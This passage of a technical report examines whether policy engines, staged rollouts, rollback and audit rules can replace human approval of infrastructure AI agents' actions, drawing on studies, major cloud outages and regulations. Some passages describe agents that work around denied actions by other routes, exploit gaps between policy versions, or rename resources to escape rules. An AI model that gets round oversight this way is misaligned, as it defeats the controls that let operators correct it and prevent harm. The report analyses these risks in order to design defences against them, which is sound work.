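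The researchers chose how often harmless changes occurred, so the 80% is not a forecast for ordinary systems. When other processes changed records at random times under heavy load, the version check needlessly blocked 4.8% to 45.5% of attempts, depending on the share of changes that were harmless.

The second check also has to run in the right place. When a separate service checked permission before the database made the change, 9.1% of decisions led to unsafe writes, all in cases where somebody withdrew permission between the two steps. With random timing, the figure never exceeded 0.5%. Policy engines commonly run outside the systems they protect, so the risk is small but real. Even a check inside the database could miss a conflict. In all 100 trials where another process was adding a reference to a file as the agent deleted it, the check found no reference and the deletion went ahead.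 The check worked only when both processes had to lock the file's record first. By the same logic, repeating F1's check would protect the restore only if the restore job also locked the volume.

### Effects that the request doesn't show

The request to restart the invoice service included the service's name and the action but not the start-up script, so no rule about the request could have been based on what the script does.

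Shell commands are the most common form of this problem. *Tether* (2026) gives the example of a rule against uploading a file copied from a list of servers. With separate tools for writing and copying files, *Tether* can express the rule directly, because each call names the files involved. With a general shell tool, the rule can only search the text of each command, and many different commands can copy a file.

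A policy engine can refuse any call it can't interpret. The engine in *LEANGUARD* (2026) does this, and on one benchmark 13% of the calls it stopped used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as general shell commands. This is safe, but it blocks the shell commands that engineers use when nothing else works.

The better fix is to give the agent narrow tools with predictable effects. A "restart" tool could block restarts of any service whose owner hasn't confirmed that restarting it loses nothing. The engine can check that confirmation, but somebody still has to read the start-up script and keep the confirmation up to date. The remaining protection against effects nobody foresaw is to limit how far a change can spread before someone notices.

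### How much of a policy can become code

Hong and colleagues also measured how much of a written policy ordinary code can enforce. They studied an airline's customer service agent, an in-car assistant and an assistant for medical records, none of which runs infrastructure. They excluded sentences that were not requirements on the agent and judged that code could enforce 42 of 51 airline rules, 17 of 18 in-car rules and 34 of 57 medical rules, or 74% overall. Most of the enforceable rules needed only simple checks, such as comparing the name on a ticket with the customer's.

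The rules that code couldn't enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. For example, the airline's agent may not offer compensation unless the customer "explicitly" asks for it. A company could write code that blocks compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but that code would also turn away a customer who asks for "some money back".

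The medical policy is the most informative, because a second group later translated the same text into Cedar. A language model drafted some of its 88 rules and an automated hazard analysis supplied the rest, so they may not match what a hospital would ask for. Hong and colleagues set aside 31 rules as out of scope, judged 34 of the other 57 enforceable, and wrote code for 23 of those. Of the remaining 11 enforceable rules, the benchmark already enforced one, and ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

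| What the agent could use | Runs that broke a coded rule | Tasks completed | Runs that broke a coded rule when the user tried to cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic web requests | 39% | 64% | 78% |
| Eight narrow tools | 23% | 59% | 62% |
| Eight narrow tools with coded rules | 0% | 67% | 0% |

Narrow tools alone reduced violations considerably. Adding the rules brought violations to zero by definition, since the code refuses any call that breaks one. The more useful result is that the agent also completed more tasks than with the narrow tools alone, possibly because each refusal explained what was wrong and the agent could try again. But the zero covers only 23 of the 88 rules, so a run could break any of the other 65 without counting as unsafe.

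### Why a high block rate can mislead

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) tried to cover more of that policy. One language model translated the text into Cedar, Cedar's tools checked for errors and contradictions, and another model judged whether the result matched the original. The researchers added some rules from Hong and colleagues' code, then replayed the recorded runs to see which ones the policies would have stopped.

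The policies stopped nearly every run in which the agent tried to write to a medical record. Across the three sets of tools, they stopped 253 of 259 such runs on ordinary tasks and all 99 on tasks where the user tried to cause a violation.

This is evidence that the Cedar policies cover many more situations than the 23 hand-coded rules, but not that anyone could work with them. The ordinary tasks included legitimate requests to write, such as ordering a medication, and a policy that banned all writing would have stopped all 259. Of the 86 runs that tried to write and obeyed all 23 coded rules, the Cedar policies stopped 85. A replay also gives the agent no chance to correct itself after a refusal. Agents had that chance in the live tests, which may be why the coded rules did not reduce task completion there. Mondl and colleagues state that they evaluated coverage and not usefulness.

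The two rules that triggered most often, 416 times each, both require human confirmation. One requires the agent to restate the patient's identity and have the user confirm it before any write. The other requires the user to confirm the exact content. In the code, both depend on the same recorded fact, so they trigger together. An organisation that formalised this policy to avoid human approval would still need it for the rules that trigger most often. The volunteers who wrote their own permission rules also kept human approval, mostly choosing "ask".

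The translation also lost some meaning. The policy allows an urgent order only if the user asked for one. The software checks this by searching the user's messages for words such as "urgent" and "asap", so "this isn't urgent" could count as a request for urgency, and Cedar would then apply its rule correctly to false information.

An infrastructure policy might be easier to formalise, because cloud providers already record the size, cost and owner of each resource as data. But these medical results can't show whether it is, or how many of the policy's rules would end in a request for approval.

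### When AI writes the rules

When engineers write rules by hand, "the bottleneck simply moves from the model to the policy engineer" (*NOMOS*, 2026). Several groups have therefore used language models to write the rules.

*ARPACCINO* (Romeo, Arena and colleagues, 2025) tests a system that turns a plain-language request into a Rego rule, checks a Terraform plan against it, and edits the configuration if the plan fails. GPT-4o wrote no valid rules for five requests without help, but got all five right when given documentation and a tool that reported its errors. Claude Sonnet 4 got all five right without help. These models are now old and newer ones would probably do better, but five requests are too few to show how reliable any system is. A system that got a third of its rules wrong would still get five right in a row about 13% of the time.

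The automatic check covers only syntax. A human expert, or something standing in for one, decides whether each rule means what the user intended, and Romeo and colleagues leave automating that decision to future work. It can be a difficult one. Their sample request was to allow only virtual machines with four cores, and the generated rule begins:

```
resource := input.planned_values
  .root_module.resources[_].values
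```

This rule checks only the resources in the main configuration. Terraform lists resources from reusable modules in another part of the plan, so a machine with two cores would pass if someone had defined it in a module. The rule is valid and gives the right answer on the sample, so an expert in a hurry could easily approve it.

A mathematical proof helps only with part of this problem. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model write both a policy program *p* and the formal conditions it must meet. A verifier then tries to prove the statement

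{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>},

which means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold before *p* runs, the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> will hold afterwards. Suppose the user wants to protect production databases, and the model writes a condition about databases whose names start with "prod". The verifier can prove that the program protects those, and the agent can still delete a production database called "billing".

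Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the user checking the conditions by hand. While the agent runs, another model reads the agent's data and fills in the facts that the program needs. The proof therefore covers one step, while the steps before and after it rely on a model's reading.

Tests can repeat the mistakes of the rules they check. *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) generates tests from the same extracted policy parts as the rule, so misreading those parts can produce a wrong rule and tests that it passes. In *Reparo* (2026), automatic repair made 99–100% of the larger models' policies valid, but scores for correct decisions were only 82–86.5% for Cedar and 76–80% for Rego. Scores were higher for a third language, whose test cases depended on fewer conditions.

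A person still has to check what each rule means, but far less often than they would have to approve actions. Checking 88 rules at an hour each would take 88 hours. Approving 1,000 actions a day at two minutes each would take that many hours in under three days. But a mistake in a rule does more harm than a mistaken approval, because the engine repeats it every time the rule applies.

### Refusals, exceptions and detours

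In field tests, Mondl and colleagues found that overly narrow policies, which block too many actions, make agents so much less useful that developers switch the protection off entirely.

Rules can reach that point without a very high error rate. Suppose agents carry out 1,000 tasks a day, one of them harmful, under rules as imprecise as Kekatos and colleagues' five. The rules would flag about 293 harmless tasks a day and have a 70% chance of flagging the harmful one. At two minutes per flag, a person would need nearly ten hours to review them. Kekatos and colleagues consider rules this imprecise suitable for choosing what people should review, but not for blocking. Hong and colleagues avoided a refusal rate this high by using narrow checks that compared each call with actual records.

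Teams under pressure usually add exceptions before they abandon a rule. Exempting databases whose names begin with "tmp" from F1 would end many complaints, but an agent that can rename databases could then exempt any of them. A safer exception would apply to one named database, expire on a set date, and depend on a label that the agent can't edit.

When an agent is denied an action, it sometimes looks for another way to reach its goal, as Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes. A policy should therefore prohibit the outcome through every tool that could produce it, including direct calls to the cloud provider. Pausing a task after several denials also makes sense, because each new attempt may find a gap in the policy.

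The wording of a refusal affects what the agent does next. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and measured how often small open models retried them. When the refusal said only that the record's version had changed and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried 48.2% of the time. When it named the failed condition and gave the current value, they retried 1.6% of the time. Most of the improvement came from giving the models current information and telling them that a safety condition had failed. The check must still block the remaining attempts.

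## How staged rollout and rollback limit the damage

Human approval and policy checks both happen before a change, so both depend on predicting its effects. Both would miss that restarting the invoice service clears its queue unless somebody had read the start-up script. A staged rollout instead applies the change to a small sample first and measures the effects. The third premise of the case for replacing human approval is that staged rollout and rollback limit the damage from whatever the rules miss. This holds for faults that show up quickly in a small sample and that a team can undo. But several of the largest recent outages came from faults that a small sample didn't quickly reveal, or from changes that nobody staged.

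### What happens at each stage

Suppose an agent submits a change to the settings of a web service that runs on 200 servers and handles 1,000 requests a second. In a canary release, deployment software first applies the change to 2 of the servers, which receive 1% of the requests.

The software then waits, because some faults take time to appear. A program that slowly uses up memory may run well for an hour before it fails. During the wait, the software compares the 2 changed servers with a control group of 2 servers that keep the old settings. Comparing the changed servers with their own past would be less reliable, because a jump in errors at noon might come from the lunchtime rush, which also reaches the control group.

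If the changed servers do clearly worse on errors, speed or memory use, the software rolls the change back without waiting for human approval. Otherwise, it extends the change to 10% of servers, then half, then all of them, waiting and comparing again at each stage. A policy engine can support this by refusing changes that lack a rollout plan.

Staged rollout tests changes on real users. A canary release exposes a bad change by harming a few of them, whereas a person who correctly rejects the change prevents that harm.

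### How many requests it takes to see a fault

If a fault breaks a share *r* of requests, the chance that *n* requests include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the number of requests *n* has to be roughly 3/*r*, where *r* is the fraction of requests that fail. A fault that breaks 0.1% of requests therefore takes about 3,000 requests to reveal. The canary servers in the example receive 10 requests a second, so they reach that number in five minutes.

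A low-traffic service takes much longer. If the billing service produces 2,000 reports a day and the canary handles 5% of them, the canary needs a month to handle 3,000. The team could send half the reports through the canary and finish in three days, but then the fault would reach half of the users.

Healthy services also produce some errors, so a single failure proves little. Let *b* be the normal error rate. To tell a rate of *b* + *r* from a rate of *b*, each group needs approximately

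*n* = (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² × [*b*(1 − *b*) + (*b* + *r*)(1 − *b* − *r*)] / *r*²

requests, where *z*<sub>1</sub> sets how rarely the software may raise a false alarm and *z*<sub>2</sub> how rarely it may miss a real fault. If both chances are 5%, each *z* is 1.645. With a normal error rate of 0.05%, the same small fault now takes about 22,000 requests in each group, or 36 minutes.

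A 5% false alarm rate is also too high for a busy fleet of agents. If the agents made 1,000 harmless changes a day, the software would reverse about 50 of them, and more if it compared several measurements and reacted to any one of them. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% roughly doubles the wait, to 75 minutes.

Staged rollout can therefore develop its own queue. If agents make 1,000 changes a day to this service and each spends 36 minutes in its first stage, about 25 are in that stage at any moment. Giving each change its own canary servers separates them at first, but they overlap as they reach more servers, and any of them could then be causing a rise in errors. Testing changes one at a time would allow only 40 a day. Bundling them would bring back the large releases that DORA blames on slow approval.

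### How much harm the stages prevent

Consider a worse fault, which breaks 20% of requests. If the agent changes all 200 servers at once and engineers need ten minutes to notice and reverse it, 120,000 requests fail. With stages, the expected number of failures is

*r* × *R* × Σ *s*<sub>i</sub> *T*<sub>i</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub>,

where *R* is the number of requests a second, *s*<sub>i</sub> is the share of servers changed in stage *i*, *T*<sub>i</sub> is the stage's length in seconds, and *m*<sub>i</sub> is the chance that every earlier stage missed the fault. The table assumes ten-minute stages at 1%, 10%, 50% and 100%, with a decision at the end of each.

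| How the change goes out | Expected failed requests |
|---|---|
| To all servers at once | 120,000 |
| In stages, each with its own 90% chance of catching the fault | 3,120 |
| In stages, where 90% of such faults show at 1% and the rest only at 100% | 20,400 |

The first stage catches 90% of faults in both staged cases, but the expected harm is more than six times higher in one than in the other. A fault that the first stage misses because nothing triggers it will often get past the second stage for the same reason. When that happens, the stages add to the harm, because users in the early groups are affected for half an hour before anybody notices. Even so, the expected harm in the third row is 83% lower than in the first.

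Teams also need to limit total failures, and they can do this with an error budget. This is the amount of failure they agree to tolerate over a period. If a team promises that 99.9% of a service's roughly 2.6 billion monthly requests will succeed, about 2.6 million can fail. Once failures use up the budget, the team releases only repairs until reliability recovers.

In this example, normal errors take half of the budget, leaving 1.3 million failures for mistakes. If 1% of the agents' 1,000 daily changes contained a fault like the one above, releasing each change to all servers at once would use up the budget on the second day. The more optimistic staged case would use 72% of it in a month, and the less optimistic one would exhaust it in a week. Exhausting the budget would stop the agents even if every change had passed its checks and nobody knew which ones were to blame. But the budget counts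 only measured failures, and it stops releases only after the harm has happened.

### When an update skips the stages

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside customers' Windows computers. It releases new versions in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters. But it sent data files describing new threats without staging, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed the Windows computers that loaded it.

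CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, ten days later.

An automatic check had passed the file because the checking program was written for 21 input values, but the security software supplied only 20. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st place, so the software had never tried to read the missing value. A policy engine can make the same kind of mistake if it relies on a wrong description of the system it protects. A canary release would very probably have caught this error, since computers crashed the next time Windows sent a common type of internal message. CrowdStrike has since started releasing these files in widening stages, with a waiting period after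 each, and has added rollback.

Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for a large share of websites, had two outages of this type in late 2025. According to its own reports, the first began on 18 November, when a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows. The query fed a data file used to recognise automated visitors. The file doubled in size and spread across the network, where it exceeded a limit in the software that handles customers' traffic and crashed it. Cloudflare was introducing the permission change gradually, but no stage tested the file. The partial rollout also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes and produced a bad file only when it ran on a part of the database that had already been changed, so the network kept recovering and failing, and engineers first suspected an attack.

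On 5 December, Cloudflare was rolling out a change in stages to protect customers against a newly published vulnerability. It then made what looked like a minor change, switching off an internal testing tool, through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds instead of in stages. This triggered an old bug, and about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare served failed for about 25 minutes.

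A staged rollout process can also exist without being enforced. Google Cloud's *Service Health* describes an incident in which a change to a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on or off, spread rapidly because the system didn't enforce the safety checks meant to slow it down. An agent will probably follow an unenforced rollout procedure, as it would any other instruction, but it might not.

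### When staging has nothing to measure

Google's outage of 12 June 2025 began in Service Control, the system that checks whether each request to Google Cloud is authorised and within the customer's quota. Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted as *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), says that engineers added new quota checks on 29 May and released the code region by region. The release went smoothly because the faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout.

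Two weeks later, somebody inserted a policy with blank fields. The system copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. Google had rolled out the code in stages, but there was nothing to measure during those stages, and it hadn't staged the policy data at all. Google says a feature flag on the new code would have caught the problem.

Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40. One large region still took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because its servers restarted together and overloaded a shared database. The outage also took down the monitoring that some customers ran on Google Cloud. A canary comparison relying on that monitoring would have had no data, so a rollout should stop when its measurements disappear.

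Microsoft's outage of November 2026 is harder to reconcile with the third premise. Microsoft tests changes in laboratories and on small parts of its network before wide release, according to *Microsoft bug undetected since July triggered worldwide outage* (The Straits Times, 2026). The faulty update passed load tests and then ran worldwide for more than three months. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests had used weaker machines with fewer processor cores, and that the fault was worse on newer machines with more cores.

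Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and video service, then moved automatically to the servers that also carried email traffic. An unrelated problem had already removed nearly 14% of those servers' capacity, which alone would raise the load on the rest by about 16%. When a server failed, automation sent its work to a healthy one, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

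No practical waiting period would have been long enough. If the conditions that trigger a fault arise once in 100 days on average, a one-week stage has about a 7% chance of including them. The Straits Times reports that rolling back recent updates had no effect either, because the fault wasn't in a recent update. Microsoft took about 15 hours to recognise the wider problem and another 15 to start deploying a repair. A fleet that made 1,000 changes a day would have added 100,000 in those 100 days, and many of them might depend on the faulty one.

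An infrastructure agent might well have made both outages worse. Microsoft's and Google's automation attempted the same repairs an agent might try, restarting failed servers and moving traffic to healthy ones. The servers that Microsoft brought back failed again under the waiting traffic. The rule that lets the billing agent restart services would have allowed it to keep restarting them.

Separation between systems can limit the damage even when staging can't. In August 2026, maintenance on fibre-optic cables overloaded Google's network in Oregon for 2 hours and 22 minutes, and automatic rerouting failed. Services in other regions were unaffected, according to Google Cloud's *Service Health* (2026). Restricting an agent's credentials to one region similarly limits how far the damage it causes can spread.

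### Releasing the rules in stages

Google's outage shows a risk of replacing human approvers with a policy engine. A mistaken policy applies to every agent as soon as the engine loads it, and a malformed one may stop the engine.

A team can also roll out a new rule in stages. It first tests the rule on past requests. The policy engine then evaluates the rule on live requests and records its decisions without enforcing them. If the rule wrongly blocks one request in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that at least one wrongful block will appear in the log within 3,000 requests, or three days for a fleet that makes 1,000 a day. The team then enforces the rule for a few agents and later extends enforcement to more agents.

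These stages catch rules that are too strict much more easily than rules that are too loose. People complain when a strict rule causes refusals, but the drop in refusals from a loose rule looks like an improvement until an agent does something harmful. The solver that compares two versions of a policy is a better check for loosened rules because it can find the problem before a bad request arrives.

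During a staged rollout, two versions of the rules are also in force at once. Hochstein (2025), in *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up*, asks what new problems Google might create by staging policy data, and whether inconsistency between regions could cause a future outage. A request that the new rule blocks in one region might still succeed in another, and an agent looking for a way around the refusal could find that gap by accident. Assigning each agent to one version for the whole rollout would close the gap.

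Urgent rules are the hardest to stage. CrowdStrike and Cloudflare both had fast ways to release rules because they needed to respond to attacks quickly, and a team that learns of an attack on its databases can't spend three days recording what a rule would have done. It could still apply the rule to 1% of agents for ten minutes, which is enough to find a rule that crashes the engine.

The team also has to decide what happens if the engine crashes. Google plans to make Service Control "fail open", so that it keeps serving requests when a check breaks. That makes sense for quotas, where failing open lets some customers exceed their limits for a while. If the rule against deleting data failed open, the same crash would leave every database unprotected. Failing closed would protect the databases but stop all the agents' repairs, so a team might reasonably fail open for restarts and closed for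 deletions.

### The billing proposals, one stage at a time

The three proposals for repairing the billing-report service differ in how much staging can do for them.

Proposal (a), the restart, is easy to stage if the service runs on several servers. The agent restarts one, checks that it works, and continues. If there is only one server, the restart can't be staged because it affects all users at once. Staging would also have been useless for the invoice service, because all of its servers share one queue and restarting the first server would empty that queue. The measurements would then look good, since an empty queue usually means that the service is keeping up.

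Proposal (b), the larger servers, suits a canary well. The agent can enlarge one server and compare its speed with the others. If the real problem is a slow database, the larger server will be no faster, and the company will learn this without paying to enlarge the rest. If the larger server is faster, the change will pass an automatic comparison whether or not the finance department wants to pay for it, because the cost appears only on a bill weeks later. At an extra $350 a month, the company would still have spent about $80 if it reversed the change after a week.

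Proposal (c), deleting and rebuilding the environment, has no useful canary, because erasing 1% of the database would permanently destroy 1% of the bills. The agent could instead build the new environment beside the old one, copy the data, and send 1% of report requests to the new environment. Most of the job would then be measurable and reversible, and deleting the old environment would be a separate, later decision.

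Some actions do all their harm the first time. If an agent writes a database password into a public log, limiting the change to a single server doesn't help, because one copy is enough to expose the password. The team can replace the password to prevent future use, but it can't take back anything that somebody has already read. It also has to know that the leak happened, and a leaked password causes no errors to alert the team.

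### Making actions reversible

A team can often make an irreversible action reversible before an agent attempts it. The simplest way is to take a snapshot, a copy of the data at one moment. IT Brew's *how reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) describes a "rewind" feature, sold by the security company Rubrik, that uses snapshots to undo agents' changes to files, databases and configurations. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi warned that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own systems are harder to undo.

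Restoring a snapshot also removes legitimate changes made since it was taken. If the company takes one snapshot a day, it loses twelve hours of new bills on average when it restores one. Taking a snapshot immediately before each risky action reduces the loss to the bills that arrived between the action and the discovery of the mistake. The agent must also have no permission to delete snapshots, or one mistake could remove both the data and the copy.

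Delayed deletion works better when nobody will notice a loss for weeks. The system blocks access to the database but keeps the contents for a set period, during which anyone can restore it. Blocking access is essential, because if people could still read the data, nobody would find out that they needed it. How long to wait follows from the same reasoning as a canary. If somebody needs an old bill once in 60 days on average, the chance that the need arises during the delay is

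1 − *e*<sup>−*d*/60</sup>

for a delay of *d* days. That gives 11% for a week, 39% for a month and 78% for three months. Records that only a yearly audit uses would need more than a year, and by then storage costs may matter. Privacy law may also require the company to erase some data sooner.

Waiting for a person's approval is less worthwhile when mistakes are easy to reverse. If a restore takes an hour and loses nothing, the harm from a mistaken rebuild falls from 10,000 minutes of outage to about 60. A 20-minute wait is then worthwhile only if the approver would catch a mistake in more than one of every three rebuilds, far more than the approvers in Anthropic's experiment could catch.

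### An agent that undoes its own failures

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built a system of agents that repairs cloud services and reverses repairs that don't work. Two of its agents, for detection and diagnosis, can only read. A third plans and carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them. The system scores the severity of a state *s* as

*μ*(*s*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*A* + *w*<sub>2</sub>*V* + *w*<sub>3</sub>*L*,

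where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service commitments, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* set how much each counts. A total crash has infinite severity.

Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system recalculates the severity. If severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. If it is higher, the undo agent undoes the commands in reverse order. In one of the paper's examples, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 while servers are down and then lowers it to 11, so the system keeps the upgrade. In another, a faulty upgrade raises severity from 15 to 30, and the rollback returns it to 15.

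Rollback works only if every action can be undone. STRATUS rejects irreversible actions or replaces them with reversible ones. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

Chen and colleagues tested the design with GPT-4o on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark of simulated cloud failures.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
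| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

Retrying barely helped until the agent could restore the system to its starting state, presumably because each failed repair left it more damaged for the next attempt. The best competing agent solved 6 of the 13. A newer model would probably get more repairs right the first time and need rollback less often, but it would face the same problem when a repair failed.

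The results on a second benchmark, ITBench, are less convincing. STRATUS solved half of the benchmark's 18 problems, but in eight cases it benefited from a quirk of the test, in which restarting a failed component made the simulated fault disappear. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that restarting may not fix real faults.

The STRATUS paper proves that severity never ends up above its starting level after a repair or an undo. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which the paper concedes is hard for data inside applications and for effects on outside systems. The proof doesn't cover what happens during the attempt. The rise to 30 is "hidden" from the other agents, but customers would experience it. The guarantee also covers only harm that the score includes. Emptying the invoice queue would not affect alerts, commitments or machines, so STRATUS would not undo it.

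STRATUS allows only one agent to make changes at a time, which would be a serious restriction for a large fleet. *AOI* (2026), which describes a competing system, also criticises STRATUS for tying reasoning too closely to execution. In *AOI*'s design, the component that decides what to do can't run commands, and the one that changes the system can run only commands on a fixed list.

Evidence from live systems is limited. The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) found several operations agents in production use, with large reported savings in diagnosis time. But each report came from the operator that had built the agent, and nobody had replicated the results. STRATUS has only benchmark results.

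### When nobody knows whether the action happened

Rollback requires an accurate record of what an agent has done, and sometimes the agent doesn't have one. A cloud provider may add a server but lose its connection to the agent before confirming this. The agent receives an error, treats the request as failed, and orders another server.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of lost confirmation. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when nothing went wrong. When the confirmation disappeared, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the action in 53.3% of all trials. The main experiment used two small, older models, but newer commercial models showed the same gap between ordinary performance and recovery.

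The results depended more on the systems receiving the requests than on the agent's method. An agent can attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can detect repeats and act only once. Where the system supported these keys, recovery rose to 100%, compared with 40% for a subscription renewal with plain retries. Where the system ignored the keys, they had no effect, and in five kinds of task every retry produced a duplicate.

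Three other tasks, involving cloud, database and code changes, produced no duplicates even without key support, because a repeated request either overwrote the same state or met a database constraint that blocked it. A team can design an agent's tools so that repeating a call has no further effect. For example, the billing agent's tool could set the total number of servers to six instead of adding two on each call, so that repeated calls would still leave six.

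## Who is accountable when no person approves the action

Rollback can restore a service, but afterwards somebody still has to explain why the change happened. The fourth premise of the case for replacing human approval is that organisations can manage this without a person approving each action. Suppose that an agent restarts the invoice service under P1, the rule that permits restarts of billing services, and the restart clears the queue of unsent invoices. An auditor would ask four things:

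- Did somebody with the authority to allow this restart allow it? (authorisation)
- Was that person independent of whoever requested the restart and carried it out? (independence)
- Do records from the time prove this? (evidence)
- Who has to explain the loss and bear the consequences? (answerability)

An engineer's approval may not satisfy an auditor if the same engineer gave the agent the task, because one person has then both requested and approved the change. A rule that another team wrote could provide more independence, even though nobody reviewed the specific change.

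### What laws and standards require

Five sets of requirements cover many of the organisations that might let agents run infrastructure.

| Requirement | Who must follow it | Must a person approve each change? |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | companies listed in the US | no, companies design their own controls |
| PCI DSS, the payment-card standard | organisations that handle card data | not stated |
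| NIST SP 800-53, control CM-3 | US federal agencies and many of their cloud providers | not stated |
| EU resilience regulation | financial firms in the EU | not stated |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | providers and users of high-risk AI systems | only for some biometric identification |

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes managers assess their company's controls over financial reporting. A billing system matters to that assessment because its bills feed into reported revenue, though the Act prescribes no procedure for changing a server. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing these controls, auditors choose what to test according to risk. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Adopts New Rules for Auditors on Technology-Aided Analysis* reports that tests of controls over electronic information should include automated controls where these apply. So a control can count even if no person operates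 it. A policy engine applies its rules consistently, so an auditor can check a few decisions and then concentrate on who changed the rules.

PCI DSS requires "documented change approval by authorized parties" for production changes, as quoted in *Requirement 6.5.1* from WithPCI, a guidance site. A team that approved a class of changes in advance might count as an authorized party. A WithPCI template policy treats routine patching as "pre-approved", but the template is not an official interpretation. Stanford University's *Change Control Policy* calls for a documented approval for each change in an assessor's sample. A company that relies on rules would therefore have to link each sampled change to someone's approval of the rule that allowed it.

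CM-3 is a security control in a catalogue by NIST, the US standards institute. Its text, in FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, requires organisations to decide which types of change to control, then review each of those changes and "approve or disapprove" it in light of its effects on security and privacy. The discussion of CM-3, in Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*, lists change advisory boards as an example of a review process. The catalogue also has an optional control that requires two authorisations for a change, but FedRAMP, the programme that certifies cloud services for US agencies, doesn't include it in any of its standard sets of controls.

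The EU resilience regulation has the strictest wording on independence. Its technical standard, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024), requires financial firms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of the functions that request and implement them. This applies to all changes to software, hardware and security settings. A "function" most naturally means a department or a role, so the team that owns the rules could be the approving function and the engine its tool, but the standard doesn't confirm this reading. An engineer who approves prompts from their own agent has a weaker claim to independence. The standard also lets firms approve emergency changes after making them.

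The human oversight required by Article 14 of the AI Act is mostly supervision. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, people must be able to monitor a high-risk system, override its output and stop it. Only certain biometric identification systems require two people to separately confirm a result, with exceptions for uses such as border control. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* gives the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

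Most infrastructure agents will probably fall outside Article 14. In digital infrastructure, it covers AI that serves as a safety component. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives the example of a system that controls fire alarms in a data centre, and excludes AI that improves the infrastructure's operations. Both points reflect draft guidelines that the Commission published in May. The European Union's July amendments to the AI Act also exclude systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or performance optimisation.

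### A rule as approval in advance

Supporters of policy-as-code can argue that a rule works like the pre-approved procedure for an ITIL standard change, so whoever approved P1 approved every restart it permits.

The US government already treats its cloud providers much like this. FedRAMP's draft *RFC-0007 Significant Change Notification Standard* proposed that authorisation should allow a provider to make most changes without asking permission first. The final rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), exempt routine recurring changes from notification, and these "may occur without human intervention". Examples include adding capacity, updating firewall rules and routine patching. Providers must report larger changes, with the approver's name and title, and give 30 business days' notice of the most disruptive ones. They must also keep auditable records of how they classified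 each change.

Under these rules, restarting the billing-report service or moving it to larger servers could count as routine if the team does so regularly. Deleting and rebuilding the whole environment could not count as routine, so a notice about it would need to name an approver. But the notification rules cover only what a provider must tell the government, and the provider still has a duty under CM-3 to approve changes internally.

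Advance approval is weakest when circumstances change after somebody gives it. Suppose P1's author had in mind the report service, which can restart safely. Months later, a colleague adds the invoice service to the billing group so that its costs appear in the same budget. P1 now permits a restart that destroys invoices, although nobody has edited P1 or considered that restart.

A team has to control who can change the data a rule depends on, as well as who can change the rule. An engineer who instructs the agent and can also edit the billing group could add any service to the group and then have the agent restart it, in effect approving their own change. The EU technical standard requires firms to prevent combinations of access rights that people could use to get around controls, and this looks like one. The team has to separate these powers and also prevent the agent from changing the rules.

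The person who approves a rule should also be independent of the person who wrote it. DORA advises meeting segregation of duties requirements through peer review, and a colleague could review a rule as easily as any other code. An optional NIST control goes further by assigning the design of the change process to people not directly involved in developing the system. That protects against a team writing itself lenient rules, but people so far from the work might not know that restarting the invoice service clears its queue.

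P1 also specifies less than a standard change does, because it lets the agent decide when a restart makes sense. A narrower rule could allow the agent to restart only named services, only when memory is nearly full, and never while the accounts are closing. The person approving that rule would have a much better idea of what they were agreeing to.

Rules need regular review for the same reason. The EU standard requires firms to update access rights at least once a year, and at least every six months for systems that support critical or important functions. A "permit" rule grants access, so the same schedule would make sense for it. A fleet that makes 1,000 changes a day makes about 180,000 in six months, so the reviewer could start with actions on resources that didn't exist, or weren't in the group, when somebody last approved the rule.

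### What the log has to contain

A log entry that reads "allowed by policy" would be little use to somebody investigating the lost invoices. A better record of the restart might look like this:

```
{ "time": "2026-12-04T15:20:11Z",
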